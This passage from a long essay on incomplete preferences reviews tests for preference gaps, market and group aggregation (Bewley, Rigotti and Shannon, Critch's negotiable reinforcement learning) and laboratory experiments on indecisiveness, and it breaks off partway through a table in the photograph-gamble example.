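The critic who answered Petersen about commitments argues that an agent with foresight will work to move itself across a gap, though some people hope it would pursue improvements only among options it can rank. Suppose the agent starts with A, prefers A+ to A, and can't rank B against either. If B will lead to A+, the agent must take B, because keeping A is a dominated plan. It therefore reliably chooses B over A, even though it doesn't rank one above the other.

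Petersen answers that the agent may still end with either A+ or B, and has no reason to make one more likely than the other. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about the first step. The critic adds that the agent might use its starting point to break the tie. If it starts with A, it goes through B to A+, and if it starts with B, it stays there. Such an agent would take whatever intermediate steps lead back to the best option of the kind it started with.

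The detour shows that a gap between two outcomes doesn't stop an agent from moving from one to the other when that leads to a better outcome. It doesn't show that the agent has completed its preferences, because an agent with the order A+, A, B would also pass through B, although it likes B least.

### What an observer could see

If Petersen is right that the agent may choose differently next time, the obvious test is to offer it the same options repeatedly. But *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes that people often switch between options when they face the same choice several times, and that this might be random fluctuation around a complete ordering. People may also randomise on purpose. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) trace this to three sources: incomplete preferences, indifference and hedging.

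A small improvement makes the test more informative. Suppose an agent chooses B over A+ on one occasion and A+ over B+, a slightly better version of B, on another. No complete ordering allows both choices. The first requires B to be at least as good as A+, while the second requires A+ to be at least as good as B+, and therefore better than B. Unless the agent made a random error or changed its mind, its preferences have a gap.

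But an agent that foresees both choices and keeps what it takes will never produce this pattern. Let B+ score (3.1, 1.1), and compare the totals:

B, then A+: (3, 1) + (2, 3) = (5, 4)
A+, then B+: (2, 3) + (3.1, 1.1) = (5.1, 4.1)

The second plan is better on both scales. It would still be clearly better if a coin decided which of the two choices counts, because it would give the agent an even chance of B+ and A+, while the first plan would give an even chance of B and A+. For a far-sighted agent, then, Wentworth is right that an observer can't see the gap in a single plan.

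The gap can show if the second choice comes as a surprise, since Petersen's extended rule then permits A+ as well as B+. It can also show if we compare what an agent would choose under different offers, for instance by giving one choice each to separate agents with the same preferences. Some may take B over A+ while others take A+ over B+. This pattern would be evidence of a gap, but agents with incomplete preferences might not show it, because they can settle every gap with an arbitrary ranking, like the trader who values the rain ticket at 50 cents.

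Wentworth's test uses payments instead. Let A be the egg, B the album and A+ the egg with a dollar. Suppose an agent makes these three decisions on separate occasions, without foreseeing the others:

- When it has the egg, it won't pay a cent to swap it for the album.
- When it has the album, it won't pay a cent to swap it for the egg with a dollar.
- When it has the egg, it will pay 90 cents to add the dollar.

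If the agent's preferences were complete, the first refusal would mean that the album is worth at most a cent more to it than the egg. The second would mean that the egg with a dollar is worth at most a cent more than the album. The dollar would then be worth at most two cents, yet the agent pays 90 cents for it. A dislike of trading can't explain these choices, because it would have to be equivalent to at least 49 cents per trade to account for both refusals, and at most 10 cents for the agent to pay 90 cents for a dollar.

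An inert agent passes this test, but an agent that follows Petersen's rule may not. Losing a cent doesn't close the gap between egg and album, so the rule permits the agent to pay for the swap. Foresight is also a problem. Suppose the agent knows that it will start with an egg today and receive an album tomorrow, with a chance to swap each. If it refuses both swaps, it has an egg and an album. If it pays for both, it has an album, an egg and 98 cents. A far-sighted agent therefore won't refuse both.

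All these tests assume that the observer decides which options to offer, which is often impossible outside a laboratory. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro (2025) consider an observer who can only observe the choices people happen to face. If preferences may be incomplete, checking whether those choices fit any preference becomes computationally hard.

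## Groups and markets whose members disagree

Economists often describe a whole economy as if one person made its choices. This *representative agent* has complete preferences over the economy's total output, and its choices match the traders' combined behaviour. If trade completes preferences, a market should behave like such an agent. *Why Not Subagents?* makes this connection in its alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences".

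A market is *complete* if people can trade every good for delivery in every possible circumstance. Suppose markets are complete, no trader can influence prices, each extra unit of a good is worth less to a trader than the one before, and everyone agrees about probabilities. Trade then leads to an *efficient*, or Pareto optimal, outcome, in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. By the separation result, this outcome maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' utilities for some set of weights, so a complete ordering fits it. But the weights depend on what each trader owned at the start.

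### How wealth sets the weights

Suppose Alice's utility from p peppers and m mushrooms is 2/3 log p + 1/3 log m, and Bob's is 1/3 log p + 2/3 log m. Alice then spends two-thirds of her wealth on peppers, and Bob spends one-third of his. If Alice owns a share s of their total wealth, trade maximises s times her utility plus 1 − s times his. When there are P peppers and M mushrooms in total, the highest value this sum can reach is

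a log P + (1 − a) log M, where a = (1 + s)/3

plus a number that doesn't depend on P or M. This is the representative agent's utility function, and it changes with s. The table shows the price of a mushroom when there are 100 of each good, and whether the representative agent would rather have those totals or 125 peppers and 80 mushrooms.

| Alice's share of wealth | a | Price of a mushroom, in peppers | Better total |
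|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 7/12 | 5/7 | 125 peppers, 80 mushrooms |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | Neither |
| 1/4 | 5/12 | 7/5 | 100 of each |

Alice and Bob each keep the same tastes in every row, but the ranking of the totals reverses. The ranking would stay the same if they both spent each extra dollar in the same way, because moving wealth between them would then leave total demand unchanged.

For any given s, the weighted sum also ranks who gets what, and not just the totals, but this ranking also changes with s. Alice and Bob could fix s permanently by trading claims on every future event before they knew which of them would be richer. That would settle the weights only for the events they foresaw, and s would still depend on what they owned when they made those trades.

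*Why Not Subagents?* asks why economists who deny that real markets have a representative agent haven't got rich by arranging the missing contracts. In this example, an economist could not profit that way, because Alice and Bob have already made every worthwhile trade in each row. The orderings differ only because their wealth differs.

### Averaging beliefs and values

The members of a group may have different beliefs. The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, and later Philippe Mongin, studied whether such a group can combine its members' probabilities into one probability and their utilities into one utility function while respecting every preference all the members share. A simple bet shows why this is difficult.

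Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80 per cent, and Bob thinks it is 20 per cent. Under the bet, Bob pays Alice $10 if it rains, and Alice pays Bob $20 if it doesn't. The stakes are small enough to measure utility in dollars:

Alice expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = $4
Bob expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = $14

In the bet, Bob pays Alice $10 if it rains and Alice pays Bob $20 if it is dry. Suppose the group uses the average probability of rain, 50 per cent, and weights Alice's dollars at 0.6 and Bob's at 0.4. Rain is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 to the group, and dry weather is worth −0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 = −4. The average is −1, so the group turns down the bet even though both members want it.

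Other weights don't solve the problem. If the group favours Bob's dollars instead, swapping the two payments gives the same result. With equal weights, the group is indifferent to every transfer, so it has no reason to arrange any bet. The problem arises, for some choice of payments, at every group probability between 20 and 80 per cent.

The group could adopt Alice's 80 per cent probability of rain and favour her dollars, and it would then accept every bet of this kind that she wants. But suppose an option gives Alice a cent for certain, while Bob gains $1 if it is dry and loses $2 if it rains. Bob values his part at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 40 cents, so both want the option. At Alice's probability, Bob's part is worth −$1.40, so the group refuses. If the group puts less weight on Bob's dollars, it will still refuse a similar option in which Alice's gain is small enough. The group therefore respects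 all shared preferences only if it takes both its probability and its values from one member.

One objection is that this kind of agreement doesn't deserve respect, because Alice and Bob want the bet for contradictory reasons and it creates no money. That is a good reason for a government not to promote such bets, but it matters less for predicting trade, because people make the deals that look good to them.

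### Rewarding the better predictor

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines two people who jointly build or buy a machine and must agree on instructions for everything it might observe. If the machine can choose at random between sets of instructions at the start, the separation result applies here too, so the instructions are Pareto optimal exactly when they maximise a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. Each person's expected utility is calculated from their own beliefs, not from the group's averaged probability.

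This has a surprising effect on what the machine does later. Once it has made some observations, its weight on each person is

starting weight × probability that this person's beliefs gave to those observations

The machine therefore gives more weight to people whose predictions have come true. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. The robot then gives Alice the whole cake. If the cake looks green, Bob gets all of it. Each of them expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this arrangement, compared with 20 from an even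 split.

No fixed weights do as well. With a weight of r on Alice and 1 − r on Bob, the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if r is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits it if r is in between. The colour can matter only if r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where it could break a tie. Even then, either Alice or Bob would expect at most 20.

A milder disagreement has a smaller effect. Suppose Alice gives red a 60 per cent chance and Bob gives it 40 per cent. One red reading raises Alice's share of the weight to 0.6, so the robot still splits the cake. If it takes two independent readings and both are red, the weights are 0.36 and 0.16. Alice's share is then 0.69, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake.

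Critch describes the machine as settling bets between Alice and Bob. If they had the same beliefs, every observation would multiply the weights on their utilities by the same number, so the ratio of the weights would never change, as in Harsanyi's weighted sum. When their beliefs differ, there is still a complete ordering, but it ranks whole sets of instructions, and the machine's ranking of cake divisions depends on what colour it has seen.

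Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising their own in response. Without this assumption, Bob's eagerness to bet on green might convince Alice that he knows something she doesn't. Pareto optimality also doesn't guarantee an agreement. Instructions that always favour Alice are Pareto optimal, but Bob would do better to refuse them.

### A pizza contract that nobody signs

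Different beliefs can also remove the incentive for the pizza contract. As before, David and John start with A or B and get one offer, which is B if they have A and A+ if they have B. But now David is 95 per cent sure that they will start with B, while John thinks A and B are equally likely. If John drops his veto with probability r and David drops his with probability q, their expected scores change by

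David: 0.05 × 2r − 0.95q = 0.1r − 0.95q
John: 0.5 × 2q − 0.5r = q − 0.5r

David gains only if q is less than about 0.11r, and John gains only if q is more than 0.5r. No contract of this kind benefits both, so keeping both vetoes is undominated.

Critch's formula gives the same behaviour if the starting weights are 0.6 for David and 0.4 for John. David's share of the weight then becomes

0.57/(0.57 + 0.20) = 0.74 if they start with B
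0.03/(0.03 + 0.20) = 0.13 if they start with A

With a share above 2/3, B ranks above A+, so they keep B. With a share below 1/3, A ranks above B, so they keep A. Since both members prefer A+ to A, no single ordering of the toppings fits both decisions. The committee's preferences over toppings are still incomplete, even though it wastes nothing by its members' own standards.

*Why Not Subagents?* suggests that bets or insurance could make the argument work again when beliefs differ. Payments would help. Suppose a point is worth a dollar to each member. Swapping A for B gives David two more points and John one fewer, so David could pay John $1.50 to allow it. Swapping B for A+ gives John two more points and David one fewer, so John could pay David $1.50. Each swap would then benefit both of them when the offer arrived, whatever they had believed beforehand, and the committee would act as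 if it ranked A+ above B and B above A. The contract argument is therefore much stronger for members who can pay each other than for members who can only trade vetoes.

A bet, like the random draw in the original contract, gives the loser a reason to back out. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, simulated this with a program that moves around a grid on behalf of two owners. The first owner wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one move in five goes astray.

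In a world where every move succeeded, the program first headed towards goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves, by which point the successes had multiplied the first owner's relative weight by 1/0.8⁸, or about six. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first owner had thought failure impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero and the program went to goal 2.

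Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate how much the losing owner could still expect to get. The second owner's expectations stayed high until the program turned, then fell sharply. An owner in that position may want to end the arrangement, even though it looked good to both owners at the start.

### Trade between people with gaps

David, John, Alice and Bob each had complete preferences. Suppose now that Alice and Bob have incomplete preferences of the kind Bewley describes. Alice's income is 6 if it rains and 3 if it doesn't, and Bob's is 3 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't. Their joint income is always 9, so they could insure each other and have 4.5 each whether or not it rains. Each gets a utility of log x from an income of x, and both think the probability of rain is somewhere from 1/4 to 3/4.

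Bewley illustrates such cases with a diagram called an Edgeworth box. Its width is the total income if it rains, and its height is the total income if it doesn't. Each point is a way of dividing both totals, with Alice's share measured from the bottom left corner and Bob's from the top right. If both have complete preferences, each has one indifference curve through the starting point. Unless the curves touch there without crossing, they enclose an area of trades that both people prefer to not trading.

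A trader with a range of probabilities has a separate curve for each one, and prefers a point to the starting point only if it lies on the better side of every curve. These points form a narrower region with a corner at the starting point. Alice's region and Bob's may not overlap.

They don't overlap in this example. If the probability of rain is p, Alice breaks even on a small trade when she gets

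(p/6) ÷ ((1 − p)/3) = p/(2(1 − p))

units of dry-weather income for each unit of rainy-weather income she gives up. This is 1.5 at p = 3/4, and she must gain at every probability in her range, so she demands more than 1.5. Bob breaks even when he pays

(p/3) ÷ ((1 − p)/6) = 2p/(1 − p)

Bob's limit is only 2/3 at p = 1/4, so he will pay less than that. They can't agree on a price, so both keep what they have. If both were sure the probability was 1/2, Alice would accept anything above 0.5 and Bob would pay anything below 2, so they would trade. They would also trade if their range of probabilities were narrower than 1/3 to 2/3, though they might not insure fully.

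Bewley points out that traders with identical preferences and very unequal starting incomes may still not trade. The outcome is Pareto optimal because there is no alternative that both prefer. This is a weak kind of efficiency, because full insurance is also Pareto optimal and Alice can't rank it against her present income. Full insurance would give her a certain income of 4.5, with a utility of 1.50, while her present income has an expected utility of 1.62 if the probability of rain is 3/4 and 1.27 if it is 1/4.

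Caution alone doesn't explain why they don't trade. Alice and Bob would insure if they instead judged every option by its lowest expected utility across the same range, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule requires. Each would then value full insurance at 1.50 and the present income at 1.27. Bewley draws the same contrast in his diagrams.

### Many prices, many outcomes

Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, model traders like these in general equilibrium, where prices balance supply and demand in all markets at once. According to *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, they find that prices and allocations are indeterminate, but every equilibrium is Pareto optimal.

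In the weather example, we can choose one probability from Alice's range and one from Bob's, and work out how they would trade if those were their only probabilities. Ignoring inertia for now, every such choice gives an equilibrium for Alice and Bob with their full ranges.

| Alice's probability of rain | Bob's | Price of a unit of rainy-weather income, in dry-weather income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
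| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | Both have 4.5 in any weather |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 3 | Alice has 5.25 and Bob 3.75 in any weather |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | Alice has 3.75 and Bob 5.25 in any weather |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | Neither trades |

The price could be anything from 1/3 to 3. With less uncertainty, say a range of only 0.49 to 0.51, it would be between 0.96 and 1.04. Rigotti and Shannon show more generally that equilibria are robust to small amounts of uncertainty, and give conditions under which some assets go untraded.

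*Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty* (Dana and Riedel, 2010) extends the analysis to trade over many dates. It considers *interior* outcomes, in which nobody's consumption gets arbitrarily close to zero. Such an outcome is an equilibrium for traders with sets of probabilities exactly when it is an equilibrium for expected-utility traders who each use one member of their own set. Enlarging the sets keeps the existing equilibria and may add new ones. *Pareto Optimality and Indeterminancy of General Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* (2016) also proves an equivalence with an economy of complete preferences, so economists can find these equilibria with existing methods.

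So the market outcome usually fits a completion of each trader's preferences, but the traders' completions needn't agree. Alice and Bob have exactly the same beliefs, but in the last row of the table, an observer who assumed complete preferences would conclude that Alice expects rain and Bob doesn't. The preferences also don't determine which row we will see.

*Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium* notes that Rigotti and Shannon's guarantee of efficiency is limited to a market that opens once, before anyone learns the state of the world, and in which people trade only claims that pay out in particular states.

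Inertia rules out many of these equilibria, because it allows only trades that each person prefers to their starting position. In the weather example, only the last row remains. Dana and Riedel prove that equilibria with inertia exist in general by giving each trader a complete ordering that depends on where the trader starts. It scores a plan by

the lowest value, across the trader's probabilities, of: expected utility of the plan − expected utility of the starting position

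If a trader prefers one plan to another, the preferred plan has a higher difference at every probability, so its score is higher too. Ranking plans by score therefore completes the trader's preferences. Any equilibrium among traders who maximise these scores is also an equilibrium with inertia.

But this completion changes with the starting position. If Alice starts with 6 in the rain and 3 in dry weather, she scores that income at 0 and a guaranteed 4.5 at −0.11. If she starts with the guaranteed 4.5, she scores it at 0 and the other income at −0.23. In both cases she scores the option she starts with higher.

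### Risks that people insure and uncertainties that they keep

Dana and Riedel also describe a case where inertia affects only some kinds of insurance. Two people's incomes always add up to zero, so they could remove all their risk by pooling. Each income depends on two series of random shocks, with a standard deviation of 1 in every period. Both people know that shocks in the first series average zero, but they know only that the average in the second is between −κ and κ in each period, where κ measures their uncertainty.

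In every equilibrium they insure completely against the first series, since both agree on its odds and dislike risk. But if κ is above 1, full insurance against both series isn't an equilibrium with inertia. A shock that raises one person's income lowers the other's, and neither can rule out that the uncertain shocks will mostly favour them. At the probabilities most favourable to each person, the expected gain from those shocks outweighs the protection of insurance. When κ is at least 1, there is an equilibrium with inertia in which they don't insure against the second series at all. If they used the lowest-expected-utility rule, they would insure completely against both.

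Dana and Riedel suggest that this could partly explain why trade dried up in the financial crisis of the time. They also tentatively suggest that a regulation allowing a bank to trade only if the trade improved its position under every stress test would work like inertia and could dry up markets in the same way.

### Why some markets don't exist

Bewley speculates that gaps and inertia may explain why many insurance and forward markets don't exist, why some investors hold only a few different assets, and why some shops set prices by adding a standard mark-up. (A forward market lets people fix a price today for later delivery.) Economists have other explanations for most of these patterns.

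Private information can leave some people uninsured even when everyone has complete preferences. Suppose a policy covers a loss of $100. Half the customers have a 10 per cent chance of the loss, the other half have a 30 per cent chance, and only the customers know which group they are in. An insurer that sells to everyone breaks even at $20. If the safer customers will pay at most $15, they go without insurance, and the insurer has to charge the others $30 to break even.

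Transaction costs have a similar effect. Someone has to write an insurance contract, check each claim and enforce payment, and people won't trade if this costs more than the insurance is worth. Fees and the effort of research can also lead a small investor to hold only a few shares.

Bewley considers whether people rarely bet because each suspects the other of having secret information, which is a version of the first explanation. He finds this hard to reconcile with how fond people usually are of their own decisions. His objection is reasonable for colleagues who disagree, but it doesn't apply to an insurer, which has good reason to think that customers know more about their own health or habits. He also doubts that private information explains rigid wages, because a firm and its workers deal with each other for years and can punish anyone who abuses shared information. Yet his own account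 of wage bargaining relies on each side's view of a fair wage being private, which gives both a reason to exaggerate.

These explanations predict that markets will fail in different places. If gaps are responsible, markets should be missing where probabilities are hard to estimate, even if neither side has private information and contracts are cheap. If private information is responsible, markets should fail where one side knows more, even if the average odds are common knowledge. Transaction costs should prevent small trades most of all, and markets should appear when those costs fall. But the same risks often have all three problems. The chance that a new product will fail is hard to estimate, its maker knows more than any insurer, and a contract would have to define failure.

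The evidence from portfolios is weaker still. A theory of incomplete preferences permits an investor to hold few assets, but it usually permits many other portfolios too, so either observation would fit. Adding inertia gives a more definite prediction, that people who start with different portfolios will keep them, but fees would have much the same effect. Missing insurance is some evidence against the lowest-expected-utility rule, since traders who followed it would be keen to insure, but it doesn't favour incomplete preferences over private information or costs as an explanation. To separate these explanations, we would have to vary how vague the probabilities are while holding everyone's information and costs fixed, and ordinary markets seldom allow that.

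## Experiments with people who choose and trade

Experimenters have more control in a laboratory than in ordinary markets. But most experiments ask people to pick one of two options, and a pick doesn't tell us whether they had a preference. Danan (2005) notes in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that we can infer preferences directly from choices if we assume that preferences are complete. Without that assumption, someone who picks the album over the egg may prefer it, be indifferent or have a gap in their preferences.

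Inconsistent choices don't show whether people's preferences are incomplete. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state of the world. People knew that one state had a probability of one-third, but not the probabilities of the other two. Only 20 people made choices that fit some utility function exactly. The others may have had incomplete preferences, or they may have made mistakes. People in a similar experiment who knew all three probabilities were about as consistent, so there is no sign that unknown probabilities made choices less consistent. This doesn't rule out incomplete preferences, because people who can't rank some options can still choose consistently among them by following a fixed rule.

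A dislike of vague probabilities isn't evidence of incomplete preferences. Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments of 1961 suggested that people avoid bets with unknown odds. A person who ranks every bet by its lowest expected value would avoid them too, and that ranking is complete. Bewley accepts that Ellsberg's results neither confirm nor contradict his own theory, which doesn't predict what people will choose in those cases.

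To find gaps, experimenters have to let people do something other than choose.

### Paying to postpone

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) asked people to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money, and let them pay a small amount to postpone the choice to a later session. Someone who prefers one option has no obvious reason to pay for a delay, and neither does someone who is indifferent, since she loses nothing by taking either option now. People sometimes paid anyway, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that preferences are significantly incomplete.

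However, it can make sense for someone with complete preferences to pay for a delay. Suppose she can have a gamble or $10 for certain, and thinks that by next week she is equally likely to value the gamble at $12 or at $8. If she chooses today, either option is worth $10 to her on average. If she waits, she can take the gamble in the first case and the money in the second:

½ × 12 + ½ × 10 = $11

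So she should pay up to a dollar to wait. When people postpone a choice, that is evidence of a gap in their preferences only if we can rule out that they are keeping their options open in case their tastes change.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Experiments can also test whether people want a random draw to decide for them. Someone with complete preferences should usually prefer to decide for herself. Suppose she values a bet with unknown odds at $6, and her utility is proportional to money. If the alternative is $5 for certain, she values a coin toss between the two at $5.50, so she takes the bet. If the alternative is $7, she values the toss at $6.50, so she takes the money. She is willing to toss a coin only when the sure amount is exactly $6.

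This reasoning relies on *Certainty Independence*, a weaker version of Independence. Certainty Independence requires that a person's preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) found that about half the participants in their first experiment made choices that no theory with both complete preferences and Certainty Independence can explain.

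That leaves open which of the two assumptions failed, because some people may like to randomise when odds are unknown. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Tossing a coin to choose between a bet on red and a bet on black gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so someone who dislikes unknown odds has a reason to toss the coin. Cettolin and Riedl designed a second experiment to distinguish gaps in people's preferences from complete preferences that violate Certainty Independence. About half the participants behaved as a generalised version of Bewley's theory predicts. According to *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, mistakes, intransitive indifference and a tendency to distort probabilities can't account for the pattern, which also persisted when the experimenters changed the prize. This is stronger evidence for gaps than postponement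 is, because the second experiment directly tested the main rival explanation.

### Measuring the width of a gap

The small-improvement test can also show how wide a gap in someone's preferences is. Suppose someone compares a gamble with sure amounts that rise a dollar at a time, and can't rank it against any amount from $7 to $12. Karni and Vierø use the width of this range, here $5, to measure how incomplete her tastes are. For beliefs, they compare a bet on an event with lotteries that have the same prizes and known odds. If she can't rank a bet on rain against lotteries whose chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.6, the measure is 0.3.

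Karni and Vierø propose payment schemes that would reward people for reporting these ranges honestly, but don't test them. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a plan to find such ranges by letting people defer some of the decisions in a list. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, instead starts from a model of people who try to complete their preferences when they have to choose. Qiu derives a measure of indecisiveness from the model and reports an experiment that supports it.

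### Letting people say that they don't know

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked the 639 people in their main sample to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. In each of 50 comparisons, people could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same or say that they didn't know how they ranked them. In another part of the experiment, they faced the same comparisons but had to pick one of the gambles.

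It is hard to pay people for saying "I don't know". If that answer led to a random draw, people who like to randomise would give it too. Nielsen and Rigotti instead used each person's other answers to estimate what she liked, then paid her the gamble they predicted she would choose in a question she never saw. A "don't know" had no effect on the estimate, so people had a reason to say it when any other answer might make the estimate less accurate. Most people knew little about how the estimate worked, so the incentive was loose, but people's answers hardly changed when Nielsen and Rigotti used a very different estimation method.

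In this sample, 39 per cent of people said "I don't know" at least once. Those who did gave that answer 3.3 times on average and 17 times at most. Across the whole sample, people gave it in about 3 per cent of comparisons.

Several checks suggest that people didn't confuse gaps with indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. People also tended to report indifference when two gambles had similar payoffs and a gap when the payoffs were very different.

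Another check is less useful for distinguishing an inability to rank gambles from indifference. If someone can't rank a gamble against the reference gamble, she shouldn't prefer the reference gamble to a version of that gamble that pays more in every state. When people stated a preference in such cases, it was consistent with this 87 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent when their original answer was indifference. The two answers should differ in whether a small improvement produces a preference at all, but this check excludes cases where it produced none.

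The experiment also tested where gaps in preferences come from. In Bewley's theory, they come from beliefs, so people who are unsure of the probabilities should have more gaps.

| Group | Said "I don't know" at least once |
|---|---|
| Unsure how likely a verb was | 43% |
| Sure how likely a verb was | 36% |
| Knew the probability from the experimenters | 37% |

Uncertainty about the odds made little difference. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the gaps came from tastes, especially from not knowing how much risk to accept. This fits Aumann's theory better than Bewley's.

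The share of people who said "I don't know" rose to 76 per cent in a version that hid some payoffs and wrote others as long sums. That figure is weaker evidence of incomplete preferences, because some people may not have worked out what the gambles pay. On Gustafsson's view of preferences as dispositions, these people may have no gap in their preferences.

People violated transitivity far more often when they had to choose, and indifference and gaps in their preferences explained about a third of these violations. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, report that Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and Tejiščák (2022) also found that people chose significantly more consistently when they could decline to choose. We would expect this if people choose arbitrarily when forced to choose across gaps. But it could also happen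 without gaps, if people skip the close calls where they are most likely to make mistakes.

The same problem affects Nielsen and Rigotti's most striking figure. They found that 95 per cent of people reversed themselves at least once, stating a preference when they were free to say "I don't know" but choosing the other gamble when forced to choose. They treat this as a sign of gaps that people don't report. But a single slip in 50 comparisons is enough to put someone in this group, so the figure is weak evidence of how common gaps are. The reversals were concentrated in the comparisons where other people most often said "I don't know", which is more informative. Those comparisons were evidently hard, but a hard comparison can produce errors as well as gaps.

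Experiments with small prizes may also miss gaps that appear when the stakes are higher. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) gives the example of a person who has seen 15 draws from an urn, nine of them black. She can bet that the next draw will be black, winning $15 if it is and losing $10 if it isn't. The bet is favourable if the chance of black is above 0.4, and she may be confident enough of that to accept. If she could win $1.5 million or lose $1 million, she might be unable to decide, even though the threshold is still 0.4. (Hill assumes that she values money linearly, so this isn't ordinary risk aversion.) In Hill's theory, people have gaps when they aren't confident enough in their beliefs for the stakes involved. If this is right, an experiment with prizes of a few dollars would find fewer gaps than people have when they choose a career or an insurance policy.

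### Making the same choice five times

Dohmen and Gerasimou tested whether people become more consistent with practice. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus, each with two to four lotteries, and repeated every menu five times. Nobody received feedback between rounds, and people could avoid or put off a choice at a small expected cost.

By the last round, 57.5 per cent of people made choices that fit a complete ranking without ties, nearly twice the share in the first round. The share whose choices also fit expected utility theory nearly doubled, to 40 per cent. People also decided faster. So repetition alone can move behaviour towards a complete ordering, even when nobody trades or exploits inconsistent choices.

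It is less clear that gaps in people's preferences closed. If they had, people might have put off fewer choices in later rounds, but the rate stayed low and about the same throughout, and most of the choices they put off were from difficult menus. However, the rate had little room to fall, and some people with gaps may have chosen arbitrarily to avoid the cost of putting off a choice. They could then have become more consistent by remembering what they picked last time. People who learned to choose consistently scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who didn't, so some of the early inconsistency was probably error.

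Some switching also reflects true indifference. About a quarter of people made choices that fit a complete ranking across all 75 decisions once ties were allowed, and about half of this group showed at least one tie between different lotteries.

### What practice at trading could change

To measure reluctance to trade, an experimenter can randomly give half of a group a mug and the other half a pen, then let anyone swap. If people have complete preferences without ties and swapping is free, about half should swap, whatever their tastes, because each person has an even chance of starting with the item they like less. If far fewer than half swap, something is making people keep what they have.

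The economist John List studied collectors and dealers in real markets to see whether trading experience removes this reluctance. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard ran an experiment on the same question in which people first had to trade. Dealers have far more experience than anyone can gain in a laboratory, but people who were never reluctant to trade may be more likely to become dealers. Requiring people to trade avoids this problem because the experimenters can decide who gets the experience.

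Suppose that few people swap at first, but half of them do after some practice. This could happen in several ways:

- *Gaps close.* By handling and trading the items, people learn how much they want each one, and then swap if they prefer the other.
- *Inertia fades.* People still can't rank the mug and the pen, but they no longer favour the one they hold. If they toss a coin, half of them swap.
- *Fear fades.* People had complete preferences all along but worried about being cheated or regretting the trade. Once a few trades have gone well, they swap whenever they prefer the other item.

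The number of swaps is the same under each explanation, so we can't use it to decide which is right. A better test would use people who own neither item. On one occasion, they would choose between the mug alone and the pen plus a dollar. On another, which they didn't foresee, they would choose between the pen alone and the mug plus a dollar. As in the earlier test with A+ and B+, someone with a complete ordering would take the plain item both times only by mistake.

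| Explanation | Could people take the plain item both times before practice? | After practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps close | Yes | No |
| Inertia fades | Yes | Yes |
| Fear fades | No | No |

People with incomplete preferences may still pass the test by using a fixed rule, so experimenters would need to look at how often a whole group takes both plain items.

Only the first explanation would mean that trade had completed people's preferences. If inertia fades while gaps in their preferences remain, practice could make people easier to exploit, because their reluctance had protected them from money pumps. If practice only removes fear, the original reluctance was not evidence of gaps.

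### Bewley's photograph

Bewley suggested two experiments to distinguish his theory from the rule that ranks gambles by their lowest expected value. In one, the experimenter would offer to buy or sell small insurance policies against an event with a vague probability, such as losing a job, and compare what people at risk would pay with what people not at risk would accept. People who follow the lowest-value rule should be keen to insure, while Bewley's agents may hold back. Bewley cites a 1985 paper in which Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth found that buyers tended to offer less than sellers asked for such insurance, even when the buyers would suffer the loss themselves. But he expected any experiment of this kind to be hard to interpret.

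His other proposal is closer to a sequence of trades. The experimenter shows a participant a photograph of a stranger whose age can be checked, and offers her a series of gambles on the stranger's age. Once she accepts a gamble, the experimenter offers each new one as a replacement for the one she holds. She knows that her choices don't affect which gambles come next. At the end, she learns the stranger's age and the experimenter settles the last gamble she accepted. Some payoffs must be losses, so the experimenter may need to pay her a fixed fee for taking part.

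Suppose she thinks the probability that the stranger is over 40 is somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and consider two gambles:

| | Over 40 | 40 or under | Average at 0.4 | Average at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
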